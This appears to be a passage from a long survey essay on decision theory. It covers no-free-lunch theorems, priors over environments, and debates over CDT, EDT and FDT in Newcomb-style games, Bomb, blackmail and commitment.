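A small example shows why. Three closed boxes each contain either $0 or $1, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and keep the larger amount. She might always open boxes 1 and 2, or open box 1 and choose the next box based on what she finds. Whatever she has seen, each unopened box holds $1 in exactly half of the arrangements still possible. She therefore finds a dollar in six of the eight arrangements and averages 75 cents, whichever method she uses.

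In general, let *f* be a function that assigns a value to each place an algorithm could search. Let Φ be any measure of performance that depends only on the values found after *m* steps. For any two algorithms *a* and *b* that never search the same place twice,

$$\sum_f E(\Phi \mid f,m,a)=\sum_f E(\Phi \mid f,m,b)$$

The result depends on treating every function alike, so that the values already seen carry no information about the others. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods tie over a finite set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values among the places always produces another function in the set. If exactly one of the three boxes contains a dollar and it could be any of them, the set is closed and every method ties. If the dollar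 is always in box 1 or box 2, the set isn't closed, and someone who opens those two boxes always finds it. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a closed set.

They also extended the theorem to unequal probabilities. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains that earlier work had treated each problem as either mattering or not, whereas the extension lets some matter more than others. All algorithms then tie only if functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability.

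Decision theories don't tie so easily, because the payoff criterion assumes that agents already know the payoffs. Suppose a player chooses between an apple and a bond, each worth $1 or $100, and all four combinations are equally common. Followers of Alphabetic Decision Theory always take the apple and average $50.50, while followers of CDT take the more valuable item and average $75.25. The search theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns algorithms that have to discover the values.

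There are also exceptions when a search algorithm has to prepare for an opponent. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready consider a player who trains for a match and will then face the worst reply to her chosen move. In their smallest example, she has two moves, her opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either 1/2 or 1, so there are sixteen possible games. Suppose she can test one reply to move 1 before the match. If she switches to move 2 whenever the test shows a payoff of 1/2, her guaranteed payoff averages 0.6875 over the sixteen games. If she ignores the test and always plays move 1, it averages 0.625. The original theorem doesn't apply here because it has a condition that fails when her score depends on replies she never tested as well as on those she did.

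Decision theories tie only under a much stronger kind of equal treatment, in which every game that favours one theory over another has an equally likely mirror image. Games in which demons pay people for following Alphabetic Decision Theory would then need as much weight as ordinary choices between apples and bonds. Nobody has given a good reason to think that such games are that common.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, doesn't recommend equal weights either. He uses them to find out what assumptions a comparison depends on. An algorithm's expected performance is its performance on each problem weighted by how likely that problem is, so it scores well to the extent that it does well on the likely problems. *W*(*T*) has the same structure.

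Wolpert warns that showing the weights to be unequal doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. He proves that every algorithm also ties when we average over all possible probability distributions. Someone who rejects equal weights therefore has to defend particular unequal ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts this demand but asks the more basic question of why we should assume any prior over problems at all, including one with equal weights.

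### Giving simpler games more weight

We can make the commenter's Occamian prior precise by measuring a problem's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and giving more weight to simpler problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that with a prior of this kind, some learning algorithms do better on average than others. Wolpert replies that this is consistent with his theorems, because the advantage comes from the prior.

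The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much can depend on that choice. They study agents that act repeatedly in an unknown environment and receive a reward between 0 and 1 after each act. A policy π has the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here ν ranges over a very broad class of environments that includes every computable one, *w* is an environment's weight, and *V* is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This score is known as Legg-Hutter intelligence. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score by definition if the score uses AIXI's own weights.

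In one possible environment, the agent's first act fixes its reward forever, at 1 if it chooses the good act and 0 if it chooses any other. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight and all other environments share the rest, policies that begin with the good act score above 0.999 and the rest score below 0.001. Changing which act is the good one reverses the ranking. Leike and Hutter use this construction to find weights on which AIXI scores almost 0 while other policies score almost 1. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, weights can be chosen that bring its score as close as we like to the maximum.

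An agent may never learn that its weights are bad. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" puts much of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but never rewards it again if it departs from that policy. An agent with this prior follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it sees the same things whether or not the threat is real, so it never gets evidence against the threat.

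We could drop the weights and require only that a policy be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in their class of environments. If another policy does better somewhere, there is also a "buddy environment" that, once the two policies choose differently, rewards the original policy forever and the other never. This resembles Bentarm's argument that any two different theories each do better than the other somewhere. A forum post that Jesse Clifton coauthored makes a related point about arguments for Bayesian decision theory. Those arguments show that people who avoid strategies certain to leave them worse off behave as if they had *some* prior, but not what procedure people should use to decide.

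Perhaps some programming languages are more natural than others. Leike and Hutter think the languages behind their bad priors are unnatural, since in one of them even the shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But they know of no successful definition of "natural". We could require that a natural language be easy to translate to and from a standard language, but then we would have to choose the standard.

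These results are about policies for unknown environments, whereas the payoff criterion compares decision theories in games the players understand. But the weights can matter just as much in those games. Suppose the only possible games are Newcomb's problem, where followers of FDT get $979,000 more than followers of CDT, and Newcomb's Revenge, where they get $1,000,000 less. FDT has the higher average only if the probability of Newcomb's problem is above about 0.505. It is hard to see how a preference for short programs could settle whether that probability is 0.50 or 0.51.

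An optimality result therefore has to specify a class of environments as well as a theory. Leike and Hutter give an example where the result depends on the class. An agent that maximises its average reward under a prior eventually performs as well as possible in environments where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided it cares about a long enough future. In the class of all computable environments, where one mistake can be permanent, the same kind of agent can follow a bad policy forever.

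### Estimating the weights from experience

Instead of choosing weights in advance, one could observe which games people meet. A commenter on Bentarm's post objected that there is no "true distribution" to observe, because probabilities describe what someone knows. The commenter who had asked about the futures that lie ahead replied that there is still a fact of the matter, and that he would accept an approximation. His request seems reasonable, since insurers estimate how often houses burn down without first settling what probability is.

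Wolpert shows that we can use past success to guide a choice only if we make a further assumption. Suppose one scientist always adopts the method that did best on earlier tests, and another always adopts the method that did worst. The two do equally well on average across all possible worlds. Wolpert doesn't think anyone should copy the second scientist. He observes that nobody disputes the assumption that favours the first, but that nobody has managed to state it mathematically.

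The rest of science shares that difficulty, but comparing decision theories by their average payoffs is harder because the games we have good records of are mostly ones where CDT, EDT and FDT lead to the same choice. Nobody has counted how often people meet Newcomb's Revenge, for example.

Some commenters thought we know enough about the games agents meet to neglect Newcomb's problem. One said that if he ever seemed to face it, he would suspect a hoax, and might take only the box with the visible $1,000 in case he was hallucinating the rest. He added that it may be worth choosing a theory that does badly in Newcomb's problem if it does better in more common games. The reply was that people often face weaker versions of the problem, in which someone has an imperfect idea of what they will do, and that a theory that handles those well will also recommend one-boxing as the predictions approach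 certainty. This reply works only if one-boxing pays better in the everyday cases, and it may not when people base their predictions on things like age and education.

Frequencies can also change in response to the theory people follow. Another commenter illustrated this with the game of paper, stone and scissors. In 100 rounds, an opponent plays paper 35 times, stone 32 times and scissors 33 times. Scissors would have won 35 of those rounds and lost 32, so it looks like the best choice. But a player who adopts it permanently will soon meet an opponent who always plays stone. In the same way, blackmailers have more reason to write to people who follow a theory that recommends paying. We should then replace *P*(*G*) with the probability of meeting *G* given that one follows *T*:

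$$W(T)=\sum_G P(G\mid T)\,V(T,G)$$

This version gives a theory credit for the opportunities it brings its followers and for how well they use them. Two-boxers will object, since they already complain that one-boxers get rich by being offered better options.

As with the weights for unfairness, we can look for rankings that hold across a range of probabilities. In the example with two envelopes, people who disagree about whether game 1 has a probability of 0.95 or 0.99 can still agree that A does better than B, but the ranking changes if the probability is 0.90.

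The weights may also depend on the kind of agent. Barnett argues in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that an AI system is far more likely than a human to share the world with copies of itself and to deal with others who can read its source code. Games with accurate predictors would then get more weight for AI systems than for people, and the theory with the highest average payoff for AI systems might not be the best one for people.

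Barnett also thinks that whether we can dismiss a game as unlikely depends on what we want from a decision theory. He accepts dismissing a game that an AI system will never face when we are choosing which theory to program into it, but not when we want a theory of ideal instrumental rationality, which concerns the best means to an agent's ends. On his view, a supporter of FDT who is asked about DP(FDT) can't answer that nobody will ever set it up, unless she only wants to recommend FDT as a useful design.

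## The view that rational choice need not pay best

Many defenders of CDT hold that a decision theory is an account of which choices are rational, given what an agent wants and believes. If rational people end up poorer in some game, these philosophers consider that a fact about the game that doesn't bear on whether the theory is true. They can admit that one-boxers get richer in Newcomb's problem, and that every theory has a box game in which someone else does better, without changing their view of what the players should have chosen.

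### Riches for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper concluded from Newcomb's problem that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis gave a similar answer to the taunt "why ain'cha rich?", saying that two-boxers aren't rich because the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational.

In Gibbard and Harper's version of the transparent game, the player takes whatever is in the opaque box before she decides whether to take the $1,000. Followers of EDT take the $1,000, as followers of CDT do, so they too have to explain why players who choose rationally, by their own standard, end up with less.

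Greene thinks that people sometimes read too much into these remarks. He takes Gibbard, Harper and Lewis to say only that Newcomb's predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, and that one-boxing is irrational. It would be false to add that she rewards it *because* it is irrational. She could apply her rule whichever theory of rationality turned out to be true. A game that rewarded irrationality as such would be very different. Gaifman's Mr. Z, for example, promises Adam a bonus for choosing irrationally, and the promise becomes paradoxical as soon as Adam tries to earn the bonus.

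A reward for irrationality as such would discriminate against rational people, much as a demon who kills followers of CDT discriminates against them. But the predictor rewards the act of taking one box, so two-boxers need a separate reason to call that act irrational. They usually say that, whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes leaves a player $1,000 richer than taking one would have.

Greene makes a similar complaint about Satan's Apple, in which Eve accepts infinitely many pieces of apple and loses Eden. Arntzenius and two colleagues had suggested that Eve is punished for being unable to bind herself. Greene replies that accepting was the most effective act available at every step, because Satan designed the offer that way. Someone who cares only about the effects of acts should accept that Eve ends up badly off and not find this puzzling. He suspects that philosophers who look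 for something else to blame are also somewhat drawn to judging theories by their results.

### How it can be rational to become irrational

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) adapts a case from Schelling that needs no predictor. An armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are on their way but can't arrive in time. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family after getting the gold, so that nobody can identify him.

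The man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. When the robber threatens the children, the man says he loves them and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says the pain is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying and flees before the police arrive.

The man is rational to take the drug, but what he says and does under its influence is irrational, even though it probably saves his family. The example shows that irrationality can be useful and that a theory of rationality can recommend becoming irrational without contradicting itself.

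The robbery case doesn't show that one-boxers are irrational. Taking the drug causes the man to be safe, so CDT recommends taking it. A player facing Newcomb's boxes has no such opportunity, because the predictor has already acted. A supporter of FDT could add that the man wouldn't need the drug if the robber could tell in advance that threats wouldn't move him. The man could then refuse calmly and with good reason, because people who refuse receive fewer threats.

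Schwarz calls it "standard lore" in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better. In one of his examples, a man is blackmailed over an embarrassing secret. If he refuses to pay, both his secret and the blackmailer's crime come out. She blackmails him because she knows that paying is better for him. She would have left him alone had she known he was irrational enough to expose them both. A reader objected that the man only has to *seem* irrational. Schwarz agreed that a reputation for irrationality helps, but answered that in Newcomb's problem it would also be better to have been irrational all along, because the predictor would then very probably have supplied the million.

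Schwarz still thinks a blackmail victim should pay if $1 will save her from ruin. He assumes the blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not perfect, and that the victim will never face such a choice again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who would refuse are unlikely to receive a threat. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received one. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

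### Which payoffs should count?

Schwarz gives payoffs some role, but he says the ranking of theories depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything, so followers of CDT do far better. Over whole lifetimes, followers of FDT may do better because they receive fewer threats. He grants that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should look at lifetimes. Even then, the ranking depends on the environment, since someone might offer followers of FDT worse options than everyone else.

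In reply to a reader, he proposed a test that he considers "somewhat more adequate" for finding the right theory. It compares payoffs across a wide range of decision problems, counting them only from when the choice begins and ignoring how the agents came to face it. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test, but admits he can't prove it is the better test.

He also thinks the engineer could get the benefits of FDT by changing what an agent wants. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones can each confess or stay silent. The table gives one clone's years in prison, then the total for both.

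| Her choice | Her years if the other is silent | Her years if the other confesses | Total if the other is silent | Total if the other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Confess | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A selfish follower of CDT confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. If she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she compares the total years they would serve. Staying silent is then never worse, and it is better if the clone is silent too. Two such agents can serve one year each without following FDT. This is a reasonable answer for an engineer, but it doesn't help CDT pass Greene's test, which compares agents who have the same goals.

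### A bomb in the box

The best-known challenge to FDT from this side of the debate is "Bomb", from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise she left it empty. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right" and had planted the bomb.

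The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, but according to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. Under FDT, she reasons that if her procedure outputs "left", the simulation would have output "left" too, and the box would almost certainly have been empty.

The arithmetic looks very different before the prediction. Let *D* be the loss from burning to death, measured in dollars. A policy of taking the left box even when it appears to hold a bomb has an expected loss of

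$$10^{-24} \times D$$

while a policy of taking the right box costs $100. The first policy is better in advance if *D* is less than 10²⁶ dollars. If the agent values her life at $10 billion, the risk costs her about a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar.

MacAskill argues that this calculation is irrelevant once she knows where the bomb is. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. She needs no theory of expected utility to do this, so he thinks any plausible decision theory should respect the principle. He expects some readers to object that nobody should be completely certain of anything empirical, and answers that a similar principle would apply to near-certainty.

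Abram Demski replied to MacAskill's critique by comparing the agent to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. The loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Demski judges policies by the probabilities that define the decision problem, as they stand before the agent learns anything. He adds that anyone who poses a problem should say how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate supplies that information, and an agent who would take the left box almost never sees a bomb there.

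MacAskill objected that earlier probabilities can be a poor guide. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answered that even by her earlier probabilities, the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example, but the gambler comparison is weaker, because a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live.

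Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, so the real agent knows that the predictor made a mistake. UDT, a theory related to FDT, then recommends the right box too. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself would still choose the right box, because her choice matters to her only if she is real. UDT can't represent such selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter therefore accepted that one version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT as advice for people.

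### Objections from Bentham's Bulldog

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (also known as omnizoid), gives a less lethal example. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only the people he predicts would cut off a leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. His predictions are 99.9% accurate. Being willing to cut off a leg makes someone far more likely to wake up, so FDT recommends doing it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is absurd, because anyone making the choice has already been awake for thirty years.

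He has four objections to the claim that FDT's followers get the most utility. One is that FDT has no settled way to work out what would happen if a procedure gave a different output, so it makes no recommendations and yields no payoffs. If he is right, the figures for FDT in every payoff table are unsupported, because they assume that the predictor's answer changes with the player's. The standard stories include this assumption, but FDT itself doesn't explain it.

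Another objection is that FDT leaves agents worse off in some environments, including the objector's own. He enjoys arguing with FDT's supporters, so converting would make him worse off. Supporters can exclude such cases by counting only the utility that results from an agent's decision procedure. But followers of CDT can then count only the utility their acts cause, and followers of EDT only the utility their acts indicate. If each side uses its own measure, none has a neutral argument for its theory.

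His third objection is that EDT does better than FDT in the smoking lesion problem, because people who follow EDT smoke less and so are healthier on average. But abstaining doesn't prevent cancer, as Greene's version of the case showed. Followers of EDT are healthier on average only if following EDT is a sign of not having the lesion, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't defend that assumption.

Finally, Bentham's Bulldog says that the argument from utility leaves out the difference between useful dispositions and rational ones. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would pay $100. Philosophers who reject FDT can agree that it is useful to be someone who wouldn't pay, and still say that paying is rational once you are blackmailed. He adds that people who benefit directly from being irrational will of course do better. Greene's reply to two-boxers applies here too, since the blackmailer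 responds to whether people would pay, not to whether paying is rational.

### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

Two people who disagree about payoffs may be evaluating different things. One may be evaluating a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes a decision rational, and the other a *decision procedure*, which is a method someone uses to decide. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate determines who wins, but a beginner choosing an opening move does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out early, than with the advice "get checkmate". Likewise, a utilitarian who thinks that right acts are those that produce the most wellbeing may do more good by following rules like "almost never lie" than by calculating.

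In a forum exchange in 2019, a participant sympathetic to CDT used separate names for CDT's criterion and its procedure.

| Name | What it is | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| R_CDT | The claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value | Ask whether it is true |
| P_CDT | A procedure that selects only decisions that R_CDT counts as rational | Ask what happens to agents who use it |

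He said that academic philosophers usually mean R_CDT when they talk about CDT, while people who work on AI safety usually mean P_CDT. Someone can accept R_CDT without recommending P_CDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, if the traveller could change herself before entering the desert, becoming someone who will pay would cause the driver to rescue her. Under R_CDT, it is therefore rational for her to stop using P_CDT, but paying would still be irrational once she reached the city.

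On this account, a table of payoffs measures procedures. It can show that using the procedure P_CDT leads to poor payoffs, but the criterion of rightness R_CDT may still be true. MacAskill thinks the FDT paper is mostly about which procedure is best, so he finds its comparison with two criteria of rightness "odd".

MacAskill also doubts that FDT would be the best decision procedure. No human brain could do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment, so people need simpler rules. And in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a beloved daughter, the best theory for her depends on her circumstances and on what her parent knows. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, MacAskill would hope to learn that she follows EDT, because that would be good news about her genes. If he knew that she didn't have the gene, he would hope that she follows CDT.

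MacAskill prefers to judge everything by one standard. In his "global" version of CDT, the right act, character or rule is the one that maximises expected utility. Defecting against a twin can be the right act even when the right character is a cooperative one, as it may be if others can recognise and reward cooperative people. He doesn't like to call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition to cooperate is rational and the act it produces is irrational, so no single thing is both.

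### Making success the criterion

A supporter of the payoff criterion need not accept this division. The participant who distinguished R_CDT from P_CDT also described R_UDT, on which an act is rational only if the most successful decision procedure would choose it. The most successful procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it throughout her life. R_UDT is a criterion of rightness for acts, so it competes directly with R_CDT. It implies that leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem is itself rational, not merely the result of a useful disposition.

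A supporter of FDT in the same exchange said that his side does care mainly about criteria. He said the word "functional" reflects this, because the theory concerns which output an agent should give and leaves open how she reaches it.

The two disagreed about how much it matters that R_CDT is *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standard, people should sometimes stop deciding by it. The supporter of FDT thought this made CDT unattractive even by CDT's own standard. A follower of CDT who could change herself would adopt a strange mixture, often called "son of CDT". She would take account of predictions based on her new self but ignore those based on her old self. He saw no principled reason why the date of the change should matter so much.

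The participant sympathetic to CDT answered that many philosophers consider utilitarianism self-effacing without thinking that this refutes it. He thought R_UDT had a worse drawback, which is that it violates a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse". Under this principle, it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse, such as taking the left box in Bomb. No criterion can both satisfy the principle and avoid being self-effacing. He preferred to keep the principle, but said he could offer little support for this choice beyond his own intuition.

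A third participant wondered why there should be a correct criterion at all. Arrow's theorem shows that no method for combining people's rankings of candidates meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and perhaps no criterion of rationality can meet every reasonable condition either. The participant sympathetic to CDT allowed that there might be no correct criterion, but thought it more natural to conclude that there is one and it fails one of the conditions.

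R_UDT also has a problem with payoffs, because the most successful procedure over a lifetime depends on which games the agent is likely to meet. If officials burned followers of FDT at the stake, as in one of MacAskill's examples, a different procedure would be more successful. Whether one-boxing is rational would then depend on those officials, even if they had nothing to do with the boxes. Supporters could judge each game separately, as Greene suggests, but they would need to say when each game begins.

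Demski admits that supporters of FDT, himself included, often blur the differences between procedures, policies and acts. He defends this by arguing that the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. MacAskill, however, accepts that a good disposition can lead to a bad act. Comparing more payoffs won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same figures.

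### The box game as a test of the ideal

Skalse suggests that theory X may be right to recommend the transparent box even though followers of Y earn more. This relies on the idea that a rational choice can pay less. He compares the case to a lottery ticket, which can be irrational to buy even if it wins. Suppose a $2 ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $10 million. It is worth $1 on average, so someone who wants only money shouldn't buy it, and a buyer who wins was lucky.

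A follower of X who has worked out that X permits only the transparent box isn't declining a gamble, because she knows that the opaque box holds $2,000. The comparison with declining a gamble fits better if she hasn't yet worked out what X permits. Her ignorance could then excuse her, but a theory of ideal rationality is supposed to cover people who have finished thinking.

Followers of FDT can defend her choice by saying that if X had recommended the opaque box, its followers would have found it empty. Critics who accept Guaranteed Payoffs can't use that defence, because by their principle she should take the $2,000 she knows is there.

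The principle also causes trouble for its supporters. Take any theory X that permits at least one box in DP(X), and a player who knows what X permits:

1. If X permits the opaque box, that box is empty. Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to take the transparent box, so X permits something that the principle forbids.
2. If X doesn't permit the opaque box, it holds $2,000. Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to take it, so X forbids what the principle requires.

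No theory that gives such a player advice can satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs in its own box game. A defender of ideal rationality could limit the principle to games whose contents don't depend on what the theory permits, or allow an ideal theory to give no advice here. Either way, the defender has to make an exception for a strange game, much as supporters of the payoff criterion do when they exclude unfair ones.

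Skalse's own worry was that defending X in this way makes the right choice depend on which theory a player already follows. Rational choice often depends on facts about the chooser. Someone with a peanut allergy, for example, should avoid food that other people can enjoy, because the allergy changes what the food would do to her. But if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, a player's theory doesn't change what the opaque box would give her, which is $2,000 for either player. Her theory makes a difference only if we suppose an act as FDT does, by supposing that her procedure's output changes and the organiser's calculation changes with it.

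If X is the correct theory, the phrase "rewarding irrationality" suits the box game, since the organiser puts $2,000 in the opaque box because taking it is irrational. Greene's objection to using the phrase for Newcomb's problem doesn't apply here, because the organiser's rule refers to what rationality permits. But a believer in X still needs an independent reason to think that X is correct.

### What else could settle the matter?

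Intuitions about cases are one source of reasons, and the critics rely on the strong intuition against taking the bomb. But people have conflicting intuitions about Newcomb's problem, and Demski doesn't find the recommendation to take the bomb bizarre. Even people who share an intuition may disagree about whether it concerns the act or the sort of person one should be.

Schwarz points out that standard decision theories also rest on general arguments, especially representation theorems. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain constraints chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, for some probabilities and utilities. One such constraint is that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* should prefer *A* to *C*. Schwarz would like to know which of CDT's constraints Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

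Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could adapt Joyce's representation theorem for CDT to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it. Under FDT, an agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't have. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing this, which may entail that the supposition is false. Her probabilities would then be incoherent, but Joyce's theorem requires them to stay coherent.

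This is a fair criticism of FDT, but representation theorems don't settle which of its rivals is right, since Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's theorem supports EDT much as Joyce's supports CDT. Axioms also don't determine how to describe a game. Demski notes that in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, one could describe Bomb as a choice between a known bomb and a $100 fee, and then the agent should pay. One could also describe it as a choice made before the prediction, and then the same axioms would favour taking the left box.

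Dominance arguments have a similar limitation. An act that is better in every state is the better choice only if the states are independent of the acts, as the example of the student and her exam showed. Greene observes that followers of CDT require causal independence, while followers of EDT require that the acts give no evidence about the states. The argument for two-boxing meets the first condition but not the second, so anyone who uses it to support CDT already assumes CDT's account of independence.

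He also mentions a "principle of full information" from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. It says that if someone lacks information but can tell that she would choose the same option whatever she learned, she should choose that option now. Two-boxers can use this principle against EDT, whose followers take one box when the contents are hidden and both when they can see them. But the principle fits equally well with taking one box in both games, as FDT recommends.

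The supporter of FDT in the forum exchange asked what could make "Don't Make Things Worse" correct. He considered two possible reasons, that people value the principle for its own sake and that following it helps them get other things they want. He doubted that people care about it enough to outweigh large losses, and he denied that following it is more useful than following UDT. He asked its defenders whether they had some other reason in mind.

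*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024) argues that "winning" gives very little guidance. Depending on what the word means, either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational, or people need substantive assumptions to connect the measure of success they pursue to their ultimate goals. It concludes that we also need principles that are justified on non-practical grounds. Its examples are Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one.

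This supports the rival view's claim that payoffs alone don't define rationality. It doesn't favour CDT over FDT, because supporters of both need such principles to decide what agents should believe about the games they face.

### Recasting the dispute as one about commitment

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), suggests treating the two sides as addressing different questions. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would cover how people should bind their future selves, including to choices that will be irrational when the time comes to make them.

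Schmied begins with a near-perfect predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. The predictor makes the threat only if he expects the victim to pay. Everyone agrees that a person who can commit herself to refusing should do so. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who makes this commitment will refuse the blackmailer and pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Schmied says that she will make the same choices as a follower of FDT, without having to claim that those choices are rational or that they change the past.

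In Schmied's version of Bomb, the agent takes the box with the bomb in it because she would have committed to doing so. Schmied thinks this is psychologically possible, and compares it with deciding at night to get up early and then getting up despite not wanting to. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment if keeping it meant dying.

Whether it would be *rational* to keep it is an older philosophical question. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, which means sticking to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. Some of these arguments hold that it can be rational not to reconsider. Others evaluate ways of deliberating separately from acts, and defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act the agent doesn't prefer. If these arguments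 succeed, commitment theory is about more than forcing oneself to be irrational.

A commenter called Kenny drew the opposite lesson, that Newcomb problems show the rational algorithm to choose doesn't always output the rational act, just as the best rules for a utilitarian sometimes require acts that don't have the best results. Schmied disagreed. He offers commitment theory to make FDT's advice easier to accept, but he thinks FDT's supporters are right to call the locally irrational act correct. Another commenter objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a better understanding of rationality that needs no such split.

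Schmied calls it tautological that people should make the great commitment, but by CDT's standards they should make a narrower one. A commitment made today can't affect a prediction made yesterday, so committing to one-box in that case would cost $1,000 and gain nothing. Schmied answers that practically nobody has been predicted accurately enough in the past for this to matter. That may be true of most people, but it is a claim about which games people face, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "good".

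The proposal removes one source of confusion, since a philosopher can call two-boxing rational and still advise people to become one-boxers while they have time. But people who make the great commitment can still do worse than others in the box game. An organiser could work out what the commitment requires and put $2,000 in the opaque box if it requires taking the transparent one. People who had made the commitment would then get $1,000, while people who hadn't could get $2,000.
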